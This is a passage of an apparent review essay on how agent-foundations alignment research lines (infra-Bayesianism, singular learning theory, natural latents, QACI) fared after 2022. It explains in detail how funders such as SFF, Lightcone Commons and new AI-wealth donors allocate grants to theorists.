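Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda had the steadiest output of any line of research here. Most theories of learning assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. That assumption fails when the world contains other agents as complicated as the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each tries to learn the other's strategy from a list of possible strategies. The method that does well against everything on the list may not itself be on the list. If Alice uses that method, her strategy is not among those Bob considers.

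Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alexander Appel, in which a hypothesis can be correct about part of the world without describing the rest. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the learner aims to do as well as possible in the worst case the set allows.

Kosoy's profile page, *Vanessa Kosoy*, gives the dates of the posts that followed. In November 2021 Kosoy applied the theory to agents that are part of the physical world they reason about. Two job notices appeared in spring 2022, one for a mathematician, the kind of position that an FTX Future Fund regrant was meant to pay for. A long status report followed in April 2023, five months after FTX collapsed. Kosoy published a paper on a basic learning problem in May 2024 and announced two more, one in April 2025 and one in June.

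The latest result is in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026). In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only what that option produces. In the robust version, an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes each time, within the limits set by the true hypothesis, which the learner does not know.

Let V\* be the best average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against the adversary. The learner's regret after T rounds is how far its expected total reward falls short of that standard:

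R(T) = T × V\* − expected total reward.

Kosoy had already found a method whose regret grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, for a large class of these problems, but had not shown that it could run in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case where it can. The options and the outcomes each fill a ball in ordinary space, the reward is a linear function of both, and every hypothesis restricts the average outcome through linear equations. A further condition rules out equations whose solutions barely touch the edge of the ball. In this case, their method runs in polynomial time and its regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many rounds brings only about ten times as much regret.

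No method can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve them and most computer scientists believe none exists. Their result is therefore close to the limit of what a practical learner can do.

It is also far from an aligned AI, and the two call it a small step. In a bandit problem, a bad choice affects only that round's reward and leaves later options unchanged. But real agents can make mistakes that they cannot undo. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists three current aims: agents that can handle such traps, a theory of how learners exploit the fact that the world is built from reusable parts, and a theory of several agents learning about one another.

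The theory seems to be getting closer to experiments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, from May 2026, finds that agents built on these ideas are more robust in the worst case than standard reinforcement learning agents. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards and is one of the main methods behind current AI systems.

This line continued, and money affected its size more than its survival. Kosoy had founded a small group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), with Appel. An appeal on Manifund for a third researcher's salary raised nothing, but Pathak gives CORAL as an affiliation in the 2026 paper, so the group apparently grew anyway. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), an earlier paper in the series, lists four sources of support in its acknowledgements, so no single funder's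 decision could easily have ended the work.

### Singular learning theory and Live Theory

Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023, studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Its work is less concerned with ideal agents than the other lines of research, but it starts from equally abstract mathematics, the singular learning theory developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. The theory deals with models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

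The theory assigns each solution a learning coefficient, λ. A low λ means that a comparatively large region of parameter settings performs almost as well as the best one, so the solution is in effect simple. Watanabe's central result says that, with n training examples, an ideal statistical learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × log n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 5, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.29 and λ = 20. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 3,046 and the complicated one about 3,084, so learning favors the simple one, which has the lower score. With 20,000 examples, the scores are about 6,050 and 5,998, so learning favors the complicated one. Learning can therefore proceed in stages, with sudden changes from one kind of solution to another.

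Timaeus estimates λ while real networks train and looks for such changes. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Timaeus hopes to catch dangerous capabilities or values as they form, because intervening after training may be hopeless. Its papers that year covered how neural networks develop in stages and how attention heads, components of a language model, come to specialise. The approach's weak point is that Watanabe's result concerns a statistical ideal that ordinary training only roughly resembles. The review describes Timaeus's method as applying the measurements while pretending that real models are idealised.

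Timaeus grew to an estimated staff of ten or more by the end of 2024, and its researchers continued to publish in 2025. In *Structural Inference*, Garrett Baker, George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet measured how parts of a small language model respond to slight changes in its data.

Live Theory, led by a researcher who publishes as Sahil, is the hardest line to judge. Its premise is that a fixed formal theory may be the wrong goal. People would instead record their insights informally, and AI systems would turn them into whatever formalism a particular situation needed. The agenda does not aim at a central theorem, so its lack of one is not clear evidence that it has stalled.

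The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended support for Live Theory in 2025. Shallow Review's *Theory*, which lists active agendas from the same year, counts seven papers under High-Actuation Spaces, a related project of Sahil's. Its aim is to find methods for inferring an AI system's goals that would still work if future systems ran on a very different kind of computation. Live Theory probably continued, but publication is a poor test because the people working on it doubt the value of finished theories. Its influence may show up elsewhere. For example, Sahil persuaded the project behind *What comes with cheap math* to release its raw notes and AI conversations so that others could build on them.

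### Projects that ended

Orthogonal was a Europe-based nonprofit that worked on agent foundations. Its founder, Tamsin Leake, had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In *Orthogonal* (2023), Leake hoped for significant progress within months or years and said several promising researchers intended to join full-time. Orthogonal needed funding to hire more people and run a fellowship.

Orthogonal's main idea, QACI, was a goal defined entirely in mathematics. Roughly, the AI would work out what a particular person would have answered if given a different question and time to think, and would then act on that answer. Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believed they had filled in most of the critical details.

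QACI is not in Shallow Review's 2025 list of agendas, and no later result is known, so work on it probably stopped. Lack of money is a plausible cause, because Leake's plans needed funding just as funders were running short. The researchers may also have found a flaw or lost interest, and no public statement confirms the reason.

Refine, Conjecture's incubator for new research agendas, ended after one cohort because its organisers chose not to run a second. Nobody has published a full account of what became of each participant's agenda.

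The clearest case of a project ending for lack of money is AI Safety Support, JJ Hepburn's organisation, which supported researchers rather than research. It had acted as fiscal sponsor for Wache, who co-wrote the paper on factored space models. In a comment on the announcement *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, someone who had sought money for the organisation described a donor who could have paid for a whole year. The donor hesitated because the Long-Term Future Fund had not yet decided, and assumed that the fund had doubts. In fact the fund was short of money, which the commenter could have told the donor had they known. Because the fund did not explain its delay, the organisation lost the donor as well, though neither had rejected its work.

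### Two explanations of survival

Perhaps a line of research survives because a senior researcher with a public record leads it. Demski, Wentworth and Kosoy, who all continued, had years of published work before 2022. Work on QACI stopped, and Leake, who led it, had a much shorter record.

Two cases fit less well. Garrabrant's record was as strong as anyone's, yet work on factored sets slowed. Eisenstat had published comparatively little. His important modification of logical induction, which makes its changes of belief behave like ordinary statistical updates, was unpublished until Demski and colleagues described it in an appendix. Yet Eisenstat received more support in 2025 than Wentworth and Lorell combined. Two of the six evaluators on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main panel that year, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were from MIRI and could judge Eisenstat from direct experience.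 The individual scores are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered. Being known to the evaluators seems to help, and a public record is one way to achieve that.

The other explanation, that funders keep supporting theory when it is close to experiments on real models, fits Timaeus but not the other lines of research that lasted. Natural latents, condensation, tiling and the learning-theoretic agenda all continued through the funding shortage as mathematics, with little or no experimental work.

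Closeness to experiments may better explain the size of each line of research. Timaeus had roughly ten people or more, while Kosoy's group had two or three, and Shallow Review estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on natural abstractions. Closeness to experiments may also influence what theorists work on next. Demski moved towards a model of real AI companies, and a second MATS page describes a more speculative project of his to guess what advice engineers could draw from a finished theory. He may have done this because powerful AI seemed closer, because such work attracts support, or both.

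Theory is also easier to sustain when funding is short, because each of these lines needs only one or two salaries and no laboratory, and a half-finished proof can be resumed later. Demski lost months to grant applications and job hunting in 2024 but still completed the tiling paper by March 2025. An interruption of the same length could do more harm to someone who had not yet learned the subject.

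### Failures that leave no trace

These cases make survival look more common than it was. People still discuss natural latents and condensation because the researchers who developed them kept publishing. Someone who spent six months on a new theory of agency in 2022, failed to get a second grant and took a programming job may have left no public record of the work except a line in a funder's payout report.

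In a hypothetical group of twenty people who began lines of research in 2022, six still publish in 2026, two announced that they had stopped, and twelve stopped without saying so. An observer who finds only the first eight would conclude that 75% of the lines survived, but the true figure is 30%. This method overestimates survival whenever people quit silently more often than they continue silently.

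Surveys of the field have the same problem. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) tries to include early and obscure projects and to record those that did not work out. By its own account, it generally fails to include the early and obscure ones and mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Its paper counts can also make a small line of research look larger than it is. The ten papers listed under natural abstractions include several by university and company researchers who study how neural networks and people represent the world, with no apparent connection to Wentworth's or Eisenstat's funding.

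A fairer study would track what everyone who applied for funding in 2022 did next. Only the funders have the list of applicants. Nuño Sempere's follow-up of early Long-Term Future Fund grants came closest, but it covered only successful applicants.

The verdicts below therefore apply only to lines of research that became visible enough to judge. "None known" means no public record shows support. SFF is the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

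| Line | Support in 2022 | Support in 2025 | Latest known output | Verdict and likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling and trust (Demski) | MIRI salary | Unclear; later affiliated with AFFINE | Notes on trust between logical inductors, mid-2026 | Continued. MIRI's decision slowed it in 2024; Demski chose the new emphasis |
| Natural latents (Wentworth and Lorell) | LTFF grants to Wentworth | SFF | Paper, September 2025; later work by others | Continued and moved. A second funder was available |
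| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | MIRI and LTFF | SFF, MIRI and others | Paper, October 2026 | Continued. Several funders; money limited its size |
| Condensation (Eisenstat) | MIRI | SFF | Theory, 2025; later work by others | Continued and moved. Evaluators trusted Eisenstat |
| Factored sets (Garrabrant) | MIRI salary | None known | Paper, December 2024 | Slowed. Probably MIRI's decision |
| Singular learning theory (Timaeus) | Group not yet founded | SFF | Papers, 2025 | Continued and grew. Close to experiments |
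| Live Theory (Sahil) | None known | SFF | Related papers, 2025 | Probably continued. Hard to test |
| QACI (Orthogonal) | Group not yet founded | None known | Formal definition, 2023 | Probably stopped. Cause unknown |
| Refine (Conjecture) | Conjecture | Already closed | One cohort, 2022 | Stopped. Organisers' decision |

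## Who pays for agent foundations now

Most of the theoretical research that continued into 2025 had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Jaan Tallinn provided all the money for SFF's 2025 round. As the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in 2026, two new sources of small grants opened, and people at AI companies became rich enough to outspend all of these funders. A theorist's income depends on both who supplies the money and who decides where it goes, and at SFF these are different people.

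### How the S-Process sets a grant

SFF asks each evaluator to estimate how much good an additional dollar would do at each project. The estimates fall as a grant grows, because the first $50,000 may keep a theorist in the field while the fourth $50,000 only makes their life easier. Suppose Tallinn has $200,000 to divide between a theorist and a training programme. Two evaluators, Ann and Ben, score each successive $50,000.

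| | First $50,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, on the theorist | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Ann, on the programme | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben, on the theorist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, on the programme | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Tallinn scores the evaluators in the same way, by how much he values letting each one direct another dollar. If he trusts them equally, each directs $100,000. Ann gives her two highest scores to the theorist, so the theorist gets all of her $100,000. Ben's $100,000 goes to the programme.

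A committee that averaged the scores would instead give the programme $150,000 and the theorist $50,000. The programme's averages are 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the theorist's are 5.5, 4, 1.5 and 0.5, so three of the four highest belong to the programme. Under the S-Process, Ben's low opinion of the theorist doesn't reduce the theorist's grant unless Tallinn moves money from Ann to Ben. If Ben directed the whole budget, the theorist would get nothing. If Ann directed it all, the theorist would get only $100,000, because she rates the programme's first $100,000 above the theorist's third $50,000.

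The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the system to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. This suits research that few people can follow, since a theorist has to convince only one evaluator with a budget, rather than a majority. The 2025 round also included a simulated evaluator that averaged the evaluators' scores, but this average determined only about a tenth of the funding. Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

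### What theorists received in 2025

SFF had expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. Nine of its recommendations, worth about $1.88 million (5.5% of the round), supported foundational work on agency.

| Recipient | Recommended | Advance grant | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $20,000 | MIRI and Ashgro |
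| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 | Good Forever Foundation |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 | $20,000 | Ashgro |
| CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group | $140,000 | $50,000 | Ashgro |
| Live Theory | $128,000 | $30,000 | Epistea |
| ALTER | $82,000 | $60,000 | ALTER |
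| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | None | Ashgro |

Which grants belong on this list is debatable. SFF describes Payor's grant only as support for research that Payor leads, but Payor is known for a relative of Löb's theorem that helps explain when programs that can prove things about each other will cooperate. ALTER once hosted a position for a mathematician working with Kosoy, but it also does other things. Live Theory doubts that a fixed formal theory is the right goal. Without ALTER and Live Theory, the total falls to $1.67 million, or 4.9% of the round.

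A generous count would also include five organisations that do related work: PIBBSS, Timaeus, the Topos Institute, the Alignment in Complex Systems group and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. They bring the total to about $4.2 million, or 12%, but much of their work is fellowships, experiments or other mathematics. Both counts exclude MIRI's $1.6 million because MIRI now puts advocacy first.

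*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that AI as a whole received about 86% of the round, based on sorting 89 organisations after a brief look at their websites. On that estimate, the nine recommendations were about 6% of SFF's AI money.

SFF's evaluators sat on three panels. The largest share of the theorists' money, $832,000, came from the Freedom panel, whose stated concern was whether AI would protect or erode liberty. Two of its three evaluators gave their names, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, and neither works at MIRI. The main panel recommended $703,000. Two of its six evaluators were from MIRI, so the theorists may owe that share partly to former colleagues. Another $342,000 came from the simulated average. The Fairness panel recommended nothing for any of the nine.

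### Twelve evaluators and one donor

Theorists therefore had to convince several people, but all of them were spending Jaan Tallinn's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had previously relied less on a single funder. According to SFF, Tallinn was the largest of several funders in its 2023 round.

If he withdrew, the evaluators would have no money to distribute. Theorists might not notice for months, since they would still be living on their last grants. They would then all need new funding at about the same time, as the Future Fund's grantees did in 2022. To replace the funding from the nine recommendations, another donor would have to support about 19 researchers for a year at $100,000 each.

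Some of the organizations that host the theorists would also be in trouble. Lightcone Infrastructure, which received the grants for Wentworth and Lorell, was itself recommended for $1.3 million in the same round. MIRI received half of Eisenstat's grant. Both could probably continue to administer grants, but neither could easily pay the theorists' salaries itself.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to bring in other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the evaluators would have funded beyond the level Tallinn chose. A new donor who trusted those evaluators could start from that list without repeating the evaluation.

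### Advance grants, matching pledges and sponsors

An S-Process round takes six to eight months, and SFF pays only after it announces the recommendations. A theorist with little money left could not wait that long. SFF therefore also gives budgets to people it calls speculators, who can approve an advance, or "speculation grant", at any time. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. SFF deducts the advance from the amount the round recommends. If the advance is larger than the recommendation, the grantee keeps all of it. Payor, for example, gets $210,000, although the round recommended $202,000.

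Advances covered about 38% of the money recommended for the nine theory projects, compared with about 21% for the whole round. Three-quarters of the theorists' advances went to Wentworth, Lorell and Payor, the three people listed under their own names. Eisenstat's programme received $20,000 early and had to wait for the other $573,000.

Applications also nearly always need an advance to be evaluated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can add applications themselves but rarely do. A newcomer whose work would appeal to only one of the twelve evaluators must therefore usually first convince a speculator, who may have different tastes. The S-Process protects unusual work from a sceptical majority only after it has passed this first check.

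In 2025 applicants could also receive part of their recommended funding as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if they raise money elsewhere. Applicants who agreed to this received a boost in the evaluation and chose the matching rate, the amount Tallinn pays per dollar raised. A $70,000 pledge requires $70,000 from other donors at a rate of 1 and $280,000 at a rate of 0.25. Pledges made up 28% of the round but only 5% of the theorists' total, with $70,000 for Live Theory and $22,000 for ALTER. PIBBSS, by contrast, took all but $20,000 of its $1.01 million as a pledge.

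Matching is a sensible way to reduce dependence on one donor, but it works best for groups that can run a fundraising campaign. A lone theorist with no other donors would have gained a better score by choosing matching, but risked receiving less money.

Eight of the nine theory recommendations went through fiscal sponsors, one of which, Ashgro, was to receive about $680,000. Only ALTER's went to the group's own charity. SFF warned that Tallinn might not complete some grants if the logistics proved too difficult.

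### SFF's plans for 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated that its 2026 rounds would total $20 million to $40 million, including $14 million to $28 million for the main round, the one most relevant to theorists. It planned to announce its recommendations in September and pay the grants before the end of the year. Its 2026 records again include support for Eisenstat's programme.

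If theorists kept their 5.5% share, they would receive between $770,000 and $1.5 million from the main round, less than the $1.88 million they received in 2025. To match that amount, they would need 6.7% of the round at its maximum or 13% at its minimum. These estimates are a weak guide, though, because the 2025 round exceeded the top of its range by more than $14 million.

The remaining $6 million to $12 million was for three new rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and ways for people to enhance their own bodies and minds. The last is close to what Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to pursue during a pause in AI development. None of the three is obviously suited to funding agency theory. Tallinn's total giving could therefore grow while the part open to theorists shrank, even if nobody thought their research had become worse.

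### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka's new platform, addresses the dependence on Tallinn more directly by letting any donor who gives away enough money use the S-Process. Its first round was expected to total $15 million to $25 million, with another planned about every three months. The funders on Habryka's tentative list accounted for about $24 million.

| Funder | Expected in the first round |
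|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5 million |
| LTFF | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | About $300,000 |

Tallinn accounts for about 41% of the money on this list, compared with all of it in SFF's 2025 round. But his contribution here depended on the other funders'. Without Moskovitz, the others would have offered about $9.3 million, not quite enough to release Tallinn's $10 million. Caleb Parikh leads both of the funds on the list.

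Moskovitz's participation is surprising because in 2024 he had reservations about the rationalist community and about regranting. He was expected to put $5 million through a platform that Habryka runs, with $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Funders on the platform choose where their own money goes and can exclude any kind of recipient, but they cannot veto anyone else's grants. A theorist whom Moskovitz would rather not support could therefore still get money from Tallinn.

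When funders agree on a project, they share its cost in proportion to what each is giving away in the round. Suppose one funder has $3 million and wants to give a theorist up to $80,000, and another has $1 million and wants to give up to $120,000. They split the first $80,000 three to one, paying $60,000 and $20,000, and the second funder pays the last $40,000 alone. A fixed rule like this removes a reason to wait. As Lightcone Commons explains, every donor to a nonprofit would like to go last, because when others have already given, the donor can keep more for their own favourites. AI Safety Support lost a year's funding partly because one donor waited to see what another would do.

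Theorists should also find it easier to apply. The form has four required sections, evaluators can recommend people who never applied, and applicants don't need an advance grant to get full consideration. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, individuals are eligible, and the platform provides fiscal sponsorship if their work qualifies as charitable. Some funders can also make non-charitable grants. Parikh had found both grants to individuals and non-charitable grants awkward at the LTFF.

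Location can still be an obstacle. Habryka warned that sending money to Russia or India was almost impossible. A reader in India suggested paying for research under a service contract, which Indian law treats differently from a foreign donation. Habryka agreed to look into it.

The first objection in the comments was about speed. One commenter calculated that applicants might wait two to five months, and called this slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that the wait would average about two months after the first round, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut it to two or three weeks. The platform also allows direct grants. A person with a budget can give a theorist $10,000 immediately, and if the next round recommends funding the theorist, the first $10,000 of the recommended grant refills that budget. Habryka planned few direct grants for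 the first round.

By November 2026 the platform had decided its first round of grants. Its initial evaluators included Soares and Yudkowsky, who had lost hope in agency theory, and Habryka and Parikh, who had funded it. A sceptic cannot block a grant, so one sympathetic evaluator whom the funders trust may matter more to theorists than two doubtful ones.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. Someone who directs $500,000 earns $10,000 whether the money goes to one laboratory or to ten theorists, but ten theorists take longer to assess. Evaluators therefore still earn the least for their time on small grants to unfamiliar people, much as Open Philanthropy's staff did.

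### The Transformative AI Fund

The LTFF's direct successor takes applications at any time from individuals and organisations. It started with about $1 million. EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000 and grants above $300,000 to be rare. At the LTFF's recent average of about $40,000, the starting money would pay for about 25 grants. It could not have covered all nine theory recommendations that SFF made in 2025.

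The new fund also has a different purpose, which is to help people start organisations. EA Funds thinks the field has many courses and fellowships for training people but too few organisations to employ them. If philanthropic money is about to increase sharply, somebody has to found more organisations first, and whether a pilot happens often depends on a $25,000 grant. EA Funds wants to make such grants quickly and expects most of them to achieve little or nothing.

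That tolerance of failure should help someone with a new theory of agency. It helps less if a theorist is in their third year on the same problem, isn't starting anything new and doesn't want to run an organisation. The LTFF used to fund such people repeatedly, as it did Wentworth. The new fund was set up to find other kinds of applicants, but these theorists could still apply under its priorities, perhaps by presenting the next stage of their work as a new project.

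EA Funds declined to promise a response time until its new team could meet one. It planned to publish figures in its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge it by those reports rather than its launch announcement.

### Governments, foundations and companies

Public funding for alignment has grown, but most of it suits researchers who have an institution behind them or an experiment to run. The largest programme is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and announced 60 grantees in the first round, an acceptance rate of about 7%. The project's stated aim of helping researchers "stress-test ideas at scale" does not rule out theory, though a theorist would probably do better applying with a university's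 support.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation, chose 28 researchers for its AI2050 fellowships in 2026, 22 of them early in their careers, according to ELLIS, a European network for machine learning research. A programme this selective is more a prize for established academics than a source of income for independent researchers.

The Foresight Institute comes closer to providing what independent researchers lack. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* program offers grants, computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. It gives priority to "AI-first" projects whose members will take part in person. A theorist who uses AI to search for proofs might qualify, but would probably have to live near one of the two offices.

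Company programmes mostly fund research on the kinds of AI system the companies build. The grants in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) consist of up to $50,000 in credits for its own model-training service, so they can't be used for living expenses. The AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from leading AI developers and several philanthropists, including Tallinn, concentrates on the most advanced models and ways of evaluating them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

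A much smaller fund supports both individual researchers and theoretical work. Max Harms runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them, one of the oldest topics in agent foundations. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) explains that the fund gives prizes for work researchers have already done. The fund awarded $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, shared among about two dozen people, and hoped to give more than $60,000 in December. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a method of constructing goals that accept updates.

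Prize judges can read the finished work instead of assessing a proposal that few people understand, but researchers have to support themselves until the work is finished. At about $3,000 per person, these prizes were a bonus for people who already had an income. Harms passed over well-known contributors, including Wentworth and Soares, so that the money would go further. He also planned to make very small grants through Lightcone Commons.

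### Will AI fortunes reach theorists?

These sums are tiny compared with the fortunes that AI companies have created. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to what Americans intend to give. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expected roughly $40 billion if both Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

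The total SFF recommended for agency theory in 2025 equals about one 20,000th of Ransohoff's lower figure. The main uncertainty for theorists is therefore how much of the forecast money would go to their field. They could get nothing even if the forecast is right, and a small share could fund them well even if it is badly wrong.

The pledge by Anthropic's founders is voluntary and revocable, according to a company filing described in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Its value rose by about 40% in a month, from nearly $80 billion to $112 billion, only because the shares became more valuable. Employees may be a better prospect for small grants, but many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, which could be too late for a theorist whose funding ends that February.

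Once employees can give, a few of them could change the field's finances. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company will match their donations by as much as three to one. If the full match applied, an employee who gave $500,000 would direct $2 million, more than SFF's nine theory recommendations combined. Theorists would then need to interest only one or two people who already knew their work, perhaps from LessWrong.

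They will compete with charities working on global health and animal welfare, which are courting the same employees. The philosopher Peter Singer called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. The OpenAI Foundation is already spending but has so far shown little interest in theory. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), it announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism. It has also promised at least $1 billion within a year for areas including disease, jobs and "AI resilience", according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Of these, only AI resilience might include alignment, and the name suggests defences against misuse and accidents more than mathematical research.

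Donors who want to fund alignment will probably ask experts, who disagree about speculative research. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding reward safety researchers for choosing modest problems, and thanked those who had taken risks on ambitious problems and failed. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he was glad the Alignment Research Center had tried its theoretical programme, but he thought ambition had made the study of neural networks' internal workings substantially worse. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about 19 times what SFF recommended for agency theory in 2025. A new donor could easily give that much to one organisation like Redwood, but would struggle to find enough agency theorists to fund with it.

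New donors would also offer less protection than their number suggests. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a co-founder of the donation site Manifund, writes that he suspects Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI. He asked people familiar with the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. A fall of that size would reduce the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion, and it could hit Tallinn, Moskovitz and Anthropic's employees in the same month.

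Another of Chen's respondents thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less valuable if AI had slowed down. That may be true of experiments on the latest models. It is less clearly true of agency theory, because a long slowdown would give theorists the time their critics said they lacked, but might also take away their funders.
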